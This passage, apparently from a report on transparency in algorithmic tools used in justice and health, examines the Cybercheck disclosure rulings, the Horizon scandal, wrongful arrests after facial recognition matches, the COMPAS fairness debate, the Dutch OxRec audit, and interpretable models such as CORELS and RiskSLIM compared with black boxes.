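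A week earlier, the same court had reversed a similar order in *State v. Carr* (2024), a case against two brothers. Prosecutors believed the brothers had killed a man the day after he murdered a third brother, and Cybercheck reports placed each of the people involved near the relevant scene. Mosher testified that he was unwilling to "blindly send" the software to defence experts, even under a protective order. In another case he had offered to spend several days showing the experts how it worked. The trial judge gave prosecutors 48 hours to produce the material and excluded the reports when the prosecutors missed the deadline.

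The appeal judges thought this too severe. The trial judge could have postponed the trial, let the defence subpoena Mosher or held a hearing on whether his methods were reliable. The appeal judges also raised, but did not decide, whether the company behind Cybercheck could be treated as an arm of the state, because police are its only intended users. If so, prosecutors would have to produce its software as if it were their own. The question also matters for other private tools.

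Neither ruling settled whether Cybercheck works, and both cases went back to the trial court. Doubts had also arisen in New York, where state police cited the tool in a 2023 complaint against a man they accused of a murder twenty years earlier. In *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*, Gomez (2024) reports that the evidence might be unusable in court. Messages between an investigator and Mosher showed that both knew of prosecutors' concerns.

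These cases cannot show whether secrecy amplified an error, because no court identified a particular error. If the reports are sound, secrecy harmed the prosecution by keeping good evidence in dispute. The appeal in *Rankin* alone took about 15 months. If the reports are unsound, secrecy allowed police to use them in thousands of investigations before an outsider could check the method. An inspection of the kind Mosher offered might have shown whether the reports are sound, but only if he let the experts test the software rather than just watch it run.

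### Horizon and the presumption that computers are right

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, shows what can happen when courts trust a system that defendants cannot examine, although it is not a predictive model. The technology company Fujitsu supplied and maintained the software, which the Post Office began installing in branches in 1999. Faults in Horizon sometimes made it appear that money was missing from a branch, and the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

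English law made the figures difficult to dispute. Before 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts again presumed that a computer worked correctly without evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu held most of the evidence, including a log of known errors. For years the Post Office also denied that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, although they could.

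In 2010 a court sentenced Seema Misra, a pregnant subpostmaster from Surrey, to 15 months in prison for theft. Before the trial, her lawyers had complained that they had not received enough information about faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. A group of 555 claimants later challenged the software in a civil case, and in December 2019 the High Court found that its bugs had caused false shortfalls, twenty years after the first branches began using it. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

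An open system would very probably have reduced the harm. An accountant with the error log and full transaction records could have checked whether a known bug explained a particular shortfall. Subpostmasters, many of whom believed they were the only one with the problem, could also have discovered that others had it. The source code alone would have helped them less, since few could have read it or paid someone to.

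Opacity was only one cause. Some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about bugs while the prosecutions continued, and their failure to disclose them caused much of the harm. The presumption about computers made that failure more harmful because it left the defence to find evidence that the other side held.

### Arrests after a false face match

Police arrested Angela Lipps outside her home in Tennessee on 14 July 2025. A prosecutor in North Dakota had charged her with bank fraud in and around Fargo, a city she had never visited. ABC News reported the case in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), drawing on the lawsuit she later filed.

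A woman had used a fake identity card at several banks. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran facial recognition software on the card, and it returned a photo from Lipps's social media as a possible lead. A Fargo detective then requested a warrant for Lipps's arrest. Lipps says the woman in the banks' surveillance footage differed from her in build, facial features and tattoos.

The starting image made the lead especially weak. Even a perfect match would have shown only whose face was on the card, and because the card was fake, the woman carrying it might not have been the woman pictured.

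*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) gives the police department's timeline. Prosecutors issued the charges on 1 July, and a judge approved the warrant and Lipps's extradition. She reached the Fargo jail on 30 October, but the police say they did not learn that she was in custody until 5 December. Her lawyer told prosecutors on 12 December that there was evidence in her favour, and the detective interviewed her a week later. Bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She left jail just before Christmas after more than five months in custody, having lost her home, her car and other belongings.

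Factors other than the false match also lengthened her detention. Tennessee officials held her for several months while they dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. A North Dakota court then set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay.

Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, defended the process in March 2026, pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case. He also admitted "investigative errors" and said the facial recognition tool should not have been used, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Lipps is suing for $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit.

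In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, the legal scholar Jeffrey Vagle (2026) treats the arrest as an example of deference to a machine. He argues that an ordinary investigation would readily have shown where Lipps was, and that police instead relied on quick advice from an "oracular computer program" without knowing how it reached its result. The manufacturer had said that trained officers must corroborate a match independently.

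But access to the algorithm would probably not have spared Lipps, since the mistake would not have been visible in a neural network's numbers. Her bank records were enough to refute the match, and the case collapsed within two weeks of her lawyer raising the new evidence. Disclosing how police had used the software might have helped more. A judge who knew that the match came from a fake card, and that nobody had yet checked where Lipps was, would have had good reason to ask for more evidence before signing the warrant.

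Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, when he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, department policy already treated a match as a lead and did not allow officers to identify a suspect from it alone. If this account is correct, the detective could have avoided the mistake by following the policy, without understanding the software.

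ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed Osorio's suit to proceed in November 2026. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from being sued personally. The ruling pressures officers to check a match, whether or not anyone can inspect the software.

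Opacity may still contribute indirectly. Mitha Nandagopalan, a staff attorney at the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, warns that untested technology can compound human errors and, because it looks sophisticated, hide them. An officer shown several similar faces, each with a modest score, might trust the top result less than an officer shown only one name. These cases cannot show how often such information would change an officer's mind.

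### What known cases leave out

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many people police arrested after a match and how many of them were innocent, including those who pleaded guilty or never learned that police had used the software.

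The number of known cases depends on how many errors occur and on how likely each is to become public. Twelve known wrongful arrests could be 80 percent of 15 or 1 percent of 1,200.

Errors are also easier to detect in some settings than in others. Lipps and Osorio could prove where they had been, but a detained defendant whom a risk tool wrongly rated as dangerous has no comparable proof, because no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released (the selective labels problem). Rodriguez succeeded only because he had spent long enough in prison to know men who would show him their forms. Case records also contain few scores that were too low, since defendants rarely challenge those.

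The people who describe these cases often have a stake in them. Wexler represented defendants who wanted access to secret software, and many details of Lipps's arrest come from a complaint that the city disputes. The main facts of both cases are well supported, but the claims about what caused the harm deserve more caution.

Case records largely omit the successes of open systems. When a defence lawyer spots a wrong entry on a published points sheet and has it corrected before the hearing, there is usually no lawsuit or news report. The records also miss many errors in closed systems, because those systems are harder to examine. A count of scandals could therefore make the more secretive system look better.

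## Outside audits of systems in use

An auditor examines all the decisions a system made over some period, or a sample of them, and counts how many were wrong. This can reveal errors missing from case records, which contain only those that somebody noticed and challenged. How much the auditor can conclude depends on how much access to the system the owner or the law allows.

### Auditing from outside and from inside

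An outside auditor of a risk tool needs each person's score, a record of what the person did afterwards, and any trait to be compared, such as race. With these data alone, the auditor can calculate the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the AUC, and check whether the tool is *calibrated* across groups, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Some auditors can also submit invented cases and change one answer at a time to see how the score changes, much as Glenn Rodriguez did when he compared parole forms with other prisoners.

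An auditor with full access also has the formula, the facts officials entered and the outcome the developer built the model to predict. The auditor can recalculate every score, trace a bad one to a mistyped entry or a badly chosen weight, then correct the fault and count how many scores change.

Error rates alone cannot show that opacity amplified an error. An auditor would also have to find out how long the fault lasted and whether someone with access to the model would have caught it sooner. Risk scores do not show how a judge used them. A person counted as a false positive was rated high risk by the tool but may or may not have gone to jail. Movva (2021) argues that social context can undermine an analysis of only a system's outputs.

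### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters audited the scores in 2016. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched names and dates of birth to court records and counted a new offence within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They found errors in 3.75 percent of the 400 random cases they checked.

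Angwin and colleagues opened their news story with two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and she scored 8 out of 10 for risk of reoffending. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for another theft.

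Beyond these two cases, the reporters found a similar pattern among the 7,214 people they could follow for two years. The reporters counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
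| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. White defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low-risk rating.

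The reporters then tested whether race still made a difference between otherwise similar people. They used data on 6,172 defendants to fit a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome, in this case a higher-risk score. The factors were race, sex, age group, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher-risk score by e^0.477, or about 1.61.

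ProPublica summarised this result by saying that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. That figure fits the model's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge and has no earlier or later offences. His chance of a higher-risk score is about 18 percent if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. For a man under 25 with five earlier offences, the chance is 76 percent if he is white and 83 percent if he is Black, a relative difference of only about 10 percent. The regression does show a racial gap, but for men up to 45 facing felony charges, 45 percent is close to the largest relative difference it implies.

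### The reply that a score meant the same for both races

Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, responded with a 37-page critique in which it accused ProPublica of neglecting the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that its regression had adjusted for differences in reoffending.

The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder published in September 2016, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants. They tested for bias as psychologists do with educational tests, by asking whether a given score predicts the same result in each group. The rearrest rates were close:

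| COMPAS rating | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction of rearrest. The researchers concluded that the data contained no evidence of racial bias in COMPAS.

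Rearrest rates matched less closely for violent crime. Among people with a high score for violence, 38 percent of white defendants and 47 percent of Black defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. One would expect the opposite gap if COMPAS had exaggerated Black defendants' risk of rearrest.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the scores on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed them for people on probation or parole. This fairly limits how far the results apply, but it is also a criticism of Broward County, which was using the scores before trial. They also objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, but this matters less because the relative gap between Black and white defendants grew when they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending. The false positive rates fell to 14 percent for Black defendants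 and 5 percent for white defendants.

### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

Both sides had calculated correctly but used different definitions of fairness. A tool generally cannot satisfy both definitions when one group has a higher base rate of reoffending. In a hypothetical example, a tool rates 100 people in each of two groups. In both groups, 60 percent of those rated high risk and 20 percent of those rated low risk reoffend, so the tool is perfectly calibrated between them.

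| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Of these, reoffend | 30 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 50 | 75 |
| Of these, reoffend | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Group A has more reoffenders, so a calibrated tool has to rate more of its members as high risk. Four in ten of these additional people will not reoffend, which raises the group's false positive rate.

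Suppose an official tries to close the gap by picking 25 of Group A's high-risk members at random and changing their rating to low. Group A's false positive rate falls to 10 of 60, or 17 percent, close to Group B's. But 25 of the 75 people now rated low risk in Group A will reoffend. A low rating therefore means a 33 percent risk in Group A and a 20 percent risk in Group B, so the tool is no longer calibrated. The false negative rate in Group A also rises to 63 percent.

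The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, expressed the conflict as an equation:

False positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

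The equation shows that the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap ProPublica found in false positive rates. If COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for both races, at the overall Broward County figures of about 61 and 37 percent, the false positive rates would still be about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The actual rates were 45 and 23 percent. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to 26 percent at the same PPV would raise their false negative rate to about 62 percent.

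Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score can be calibrated and also balanced between groups, among both people who reoffend and people who don't, only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Other models besides COMPAS have this problem. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four new models on American justice data and found bias against Black people by some definitions, and no bias or bias against white people by others.

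Publishing the COMPAS formula would not have removed this conflict. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge reading a score has reason to care about calibration. A court or legislature could choose between them without knowing the formula's weights, because the choice is about values.

Both sides also measured reoffending by new arrests or charges. Flores and colleagues attributed the higher scores of Black defendants to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism". But if police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the recorded rates of reoffending partly reflect policing. A tool could then be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still overstate how much crime Black defendants will commit.

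In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) stress that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. They report that COMPAS and similar models worsen the racial bias in the data. However, they treat the Broward County records as COMPAS's training data, when ProPublica assembled those records to check scores COMPAS had already produced. Their result is better evidence about models trained on such records than about the COMPAS formula, which they could not examine.

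### The attempt to reconstruct COMPAS

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out the COMPAS formula. They subtracted an estimated age effect from each score, tried to predict the remainder, and concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race. If they are right, ProPublica's regression did not show what COMPAS computes.

Rudin and colleagues criticized ProPublica's regression mainly for assuming a straight-line relationship between age and the score. ProPublica's published table instead sorts defendants into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), but a version of the criticism still applies. The model treats everyone from 25 to 45 alike, although Rudin and colleagues estimate that the raw score falls by about 0.8 points over that range. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger, so some of the race effect in the model could be an effect of age.

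Rudin and colleagues' evidence on race is also weaker than it appears. Adding race to one of their models reduced its typical error from 0.533 to 0.524 points, which they considered a small difference. But about half the defendants were Black, and by a rough calculation, a gap of 0.2 points between them and the other defendants would produce an improvement of that size. For someone under 33, that gap is equivalent to being three or four years younger.

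A racial gap in what remained of the scores could also come from the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which the researchers did not have.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020, and Rudin and colleagues quote them in their rejoinder. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. They also objected that the models described as leaving out age still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age.

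Rudin and colleagues had found surprisingly little connection between criminal history and the general score, and had suggested that COMPAS might rely more heavily on questions about social and economic circumstances. When they repeated the analysis using arrests, they found a clearer relationship with criminal history. At least part of the weak connection had come from using the wrong input, a mistake they could have avoided if the formula had been published.

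Rudin and colleagues also draw a comparison with ProPublica, which had released its data and code. This allowed Flores and colleagues to publish a full reanalysis within four months, and others to find flaws in the regression. The company kept its formula closed, and its guide had described the effect of age as a straight line since at least 2012. Rudin and colleagues say nobody had pointed out the discrepancy before they did in 2018. The misleading description also affected how other researchers modelled the formula.

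Secrecy therefore left part of the dispute unsettled. With the formula and the questionnaire answers, researchers could have determined how COMPAS uses age, whether answers about work and education raise the scores of Black defendants, and whether the suspiciously low scores in Broward County came from typing errors. They would still have disagreed about which kind of fairness matters. Neither study showed that secrecy led to worse decisions about defendants in Broward County, because neither traced a particular fault from the formula to a court's decision.

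*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) tests how well COMPAS predicts misconduct across 40,170 jail stays. In this draft study, prepared for a New Mexico jail, Severson writes that the weights remain proprietary and that outsiders still cannot fully replicate the scores. The company says it gives agencies full access, but that access may not extend to a researcher whom an agency asks to check the tool.

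### A health-care algorithm examined with inside data

Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019) had much better access when they studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* covers 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The researchers had each patient's score, the kind of data the algorithm used, the outcome it was built to predict, and medical records showing how ill the patients were.

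Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The researchers traced the gap to the developer's decision to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as needing less. Its cost predictions were well calibrated for both races, so an auditor who had only the scores and the bills would have concluded that it was fair.

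Studies of COMPAS may have the same weakness because they use arrests to measure reoffending. Obermeyer and colleagues could use medical records to measure illness independently of spending, but auditors of risk tools have no comparable record of crimes that do not lead to an arrest.

The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The manufacturer then confirmed the problem in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers' access also let them test a repair with the manufacturer. A new version that predicted health as well as cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

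Obermeyer and colleagues could determine what was wrong, how many people it affected and how much a different design would help, none of which ProPublica could do for COMPAS. Private access was enough for this, so the developer did not have to publish the formula. But the weights alone would not have revealed the bias, because finding it also required knowing what the algorithm predicted and comparing that with patients' actual health. The study shows that access can help people find and repair an error, though it does not measure how much sooner the hospitals would have found this one if the algorithm had been public.

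### Swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. It uses OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, to estimate their risk of reoffending. The service adopted the tool in 2018, according to *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)*, state secretary van Bruggen's (2026) answers to questions from parliament.

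In February 2026 the country's justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, published an audit of the service's algorithms. Its press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), reports that OxRec contained swapped formulas and had therefore never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the recommendations had misjudged the risk. It also warned that using income and a neighbourhood score as inputs could lead to indirect discrimination.

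NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that the service uses OxRec about 44,000 times a year. At an error rate of one quarter, that is about 11,000 misjudged risks a year. According to the headline, many of the errors were underestimates, which defendants would have had little reason to challenge.

The effect on sentences is unknown. According to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, probation officers use the tool as one part of a broad investigation into a person's circumstances. Some may have set aside estimates that looked wrong.

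An outsider who compared the scores with later convictions could have found that the predictions were poor, but would have struggled to trace the problem to the swapped formulas. The inspectorate identified a specific fault that the service could repair. The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, and the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid told parliament that the service would resume using it once the improvements were complete.

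This audit also shows how long an error lasted, which ProPublica's could not. The fault affected recommendations for more than seven years, though a competent check of the installed software against the intended formulas could have revealed it at the start. Secrecy may not have caused the delay, since Seena Fazel and colleagues had published the original OxRec model in a medical journal in 2016, two years before the Dutch service began using its version. Publishing a model lets other people check its design, but someone still has to check the copy an agency runs.

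## Accuracy comparisons between interpretable models and black boxes

If complicated models make fewer mistakes, a court that switches to an interpretable one will find more of its errors but also make more. Researchers test whether complicated models are more accurate by training both types on the same records and comparing their predictions for people whose records they held out. The results depend a good deal on the interpretable model they choose, which can consist of three rules or dozens of charts.

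### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe a program called CORELS that searches for the list with the lowest value of:

Share of people misclassified + (λ × number of rules)

The second part penalizes length. For recidivism, the researchers set the penalty, λ, at 0.005 per rule, so an extra rule had to lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point, which meant about 31 fewer errors among the 6,217 people in each training set.

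CORELS produced this list from ProPublica's records for Broward County, Florida. "Yes" means a new charge within two years.

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A man of 22 with two earlier offences does not fit the first rule, because he is over 20, but he fits the second, so the list predicts a new charge. If one of those offences belongs to someone else and his lawyer has it removed, he fits none of the first three rules and the prediction changes to no new charge. The lawyer can work this out in the courtroom without a calculator. Anyone can also see that the list predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with a clean record, and can argue about whether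 a court should accept that.

The search is hard because there are so many possible lists. The Broward County records gave about 122 conditions, which can form nearly 25 billion lists of five rules. CORELS skips most of them because later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If the first two rules of a list already score worse than the best complete list found so far, the program discards every list that begins with those two. Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, writes that it finished the Broward County search in under a minute.

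The program also proves that no other list made from the same conditions does better on the training records. If the list predicts badly, the researchers therefore know they need a different type of model rather than a more thorough search. The proof does not cover new cases, so they still have to test the list on people who are not in those records.

### Points tables

Courts and hospitals have long used tables that give a person points for each risk factor. Experts usually chose the points by judgment or by rounding the weights in a regression, and Rudin writes that rounding tends to make a model less accurate. SLIM, short for Supersparse Linear Integer Model, searches directly for the whole-number points that misclassify the fewest people, with a penalty for each factor it uses. Its successor RiskSLIM produces probabilities. It minimises:

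Average of −log(probability given to what actually happened) + (λ × number of factors)

If the table gives someone a 73 percent chance of reoffending, the first part is 0.31 if the person does reoffend and 1.31 if not. The more confident a wrong prediction is, the larger this part becomes. Even a dozen possible factors, with whole-number points from −5 to 5, allow more than three trillion tables, so the program needs shortcuts like those in CORELS.

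Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, used RiskSLIM to build this table for Broward County:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under at the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanour charges | 1 |
| Any charge within the last three years | 1 |

Chance of a new charge within two years = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2 − total points))

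Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 points give chances of 12, 27, 50 and 73 percent. A 28-year-old with five earlier misdemeanour charges, the latest four years ago, has two points and so a 50 percent chance. One wrongly recorded recent charge would raise that to 73 percent.

### Additive models and the asthma rule

An additive model gives each factor its own curve and adds up the readings:

Log-odds of reoffending = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(earlier arrests) + …

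The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that can bend, as the COMPAS score seems to do with age. In one model that Wang and colleagues built for Kentucky, the curve for earlier arrests rises by 0.68 at the second arrest, 0.35 at the third, 0.23 at the fourth and 0.12 at the fifth, then stays flat. A reader can see that going from one arrest to two raises the predicted log-odds far more than going from four to five.

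Microsoft researchers developed the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of additive model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how the program takes one factor at a time, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, and adds the result to that factor's curve. The program goes through all the factors many times, then averages the curves from different samples of the data. The EBM can also include pairs of factors, such as age and arrests, which make the model more accurate but harder to read.

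An interpretable model's curves can expose a fault that an accuracy test would miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, but this was because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model's rule would have sent such patients home.

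A neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the interpretable models of the time, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. A rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and they could not tell whether the network had learned the same rule, or others like it. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the data and found the asthma effect in a single term, which a doctor could remove without changing the other terms.

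More testing on past patients would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had all received the usual care. The case is good evidence that openness can stop an error before it does harm, but someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma also had to recognise that the rule was dangerous.

### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

Many different models can be almost equally accurate on the same data. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, define it as every model of a given type that satisfies:

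Error of the model ≤ lowest error of any model of that type + ε

If the best model is wrong about 34 percent of people and ε is 1 percentage point, the Rashomon set includes every model that is wrong about 35 percent or fewer. Forecasts of human behaviour tend to have large Rashomon sets, because much of what decides the outcome is not recorded and no model can use it.

The larger the set of models that do almost as well as the best one, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Suppose a model has two weights, whose best values are 2.3 and 0.8. If all values within 0.5 of these do almost as well, the set includes a table that gives 2 points and 1 point. If only values within 0.1 do, the set includes no pair of whole numbers, and a points table will be less accurate.

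This makes it likely that a simple, accurate model exists, but does not guarantee it. Someone still has to find the model and test it against the black box.

### COMPAS against a few facts

Angelino and colleagues tested their rule lists on 6,907 people from Broward County. They divided the records into ten parts and, for each part, built a list from the other nine and tested it on that part. Most of the lists matched the one printed above, except that the second rule covered ages 21 to 22. A few had an extra rule for ages 23 to 25.

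On average, the lists made correct predictions for 66.5 percent of people, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS when medium and high scores are counted as predictions of reoffending. Accuracy varied by nearly 2 percentage points from one part of the data to another, so a difference of half a point means little. Neither did very well, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 54 percent of people.

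In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) showed that a logistic regression using only age and number of earlier convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. The study prompted equivant to say that its risk assessment had six inputs. Angelino and colleagues report a similar result with CORELS. Using only age and earlier offences, it found the same list in all ten rounds. That list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three earlier offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

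Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants. According to a later paper, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time.

These results are strong evidence that Broward County gained no accuracy from using a secret formula. They are weaker evidence about complicated models, because COMPAS is probably fairly simple. In the same paper, Angelino and colleagues tested complexity better by running eight other methods on the records, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

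ProPublica had found that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the transparent rule lists did too. None of the lists used race, even when the researchers gave CORELS the option. But Black defendants in the data had an average of 4.4 earlier crimes and white defendants 2.6, so a list that counts earlier offences will flag more Black defendants. Unlike with COMPAS, a court can see how a three-rule list makes its predictions and decide whether it is willing to count earlier offences in that way.

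### Florida and Kentucky

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly for structured data such as a table of ages, charges and convictions. Wang, Rudin and colleagues tested this on data from 1,954 people in Broward County and 250,778 in Kentucky. In each place, they predicted six kinds of reoffending over six months and over two years, for a total of twelve tasks.

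Their black boxes included XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives AUCs for predicting any reoffending within two years.

| Model | Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
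| Additive model with at most 15 factors | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| RiskSLIM points table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not available |

The claim holds up well in Broward County. The EBM did slightly better than either black box, and the highest AUC, 0.670, came from an ordinary logistic regression that Wang and colleagues considered too long to be interpretable. But the sample was so small that results shifted by 0.02 or more between rounds of testing, so the comparison could have missed a small advantage for either interpretable models or black boxes.

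The Kentucky data covered enough people to detect a difference. XGBoost had a higher AUC than every interpretable model on all twelve tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the best interpretable model was between 0.007 and 0.009 on the two-year tasks and between 0.004 and 0.015 on the six-month tasks. On the task in the table, its lead of 0.008 over the EBM means that it ranked about eight more pairs of people correctly in every 1,000.

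The gap between XGBoost and RiskSLIM's points table was much wider, at 51 pairs in 1,000. The table for Kentucky gives one point for two or more earlier arrests, a second for three or more and a third for five or more. It leaves out age. It also sorts everyone into just four groups and cannot rank people within a group.

The trade-off in Kentucky therefore depends on what a court means by interpretable. An EBM loses almost no accuracy, but it may have a chart for nearly every factor in the data, and the Kentucky records had about forty columns. A defence expert could study those charts in an afternoon. A judge with a few minutes for each bail hearing could use a table that fits on a card, but such a table loses some accuracy. The Public Safety Assessment, a readable table already in use in Kentucky, did about as well as RiskSLIM's table.

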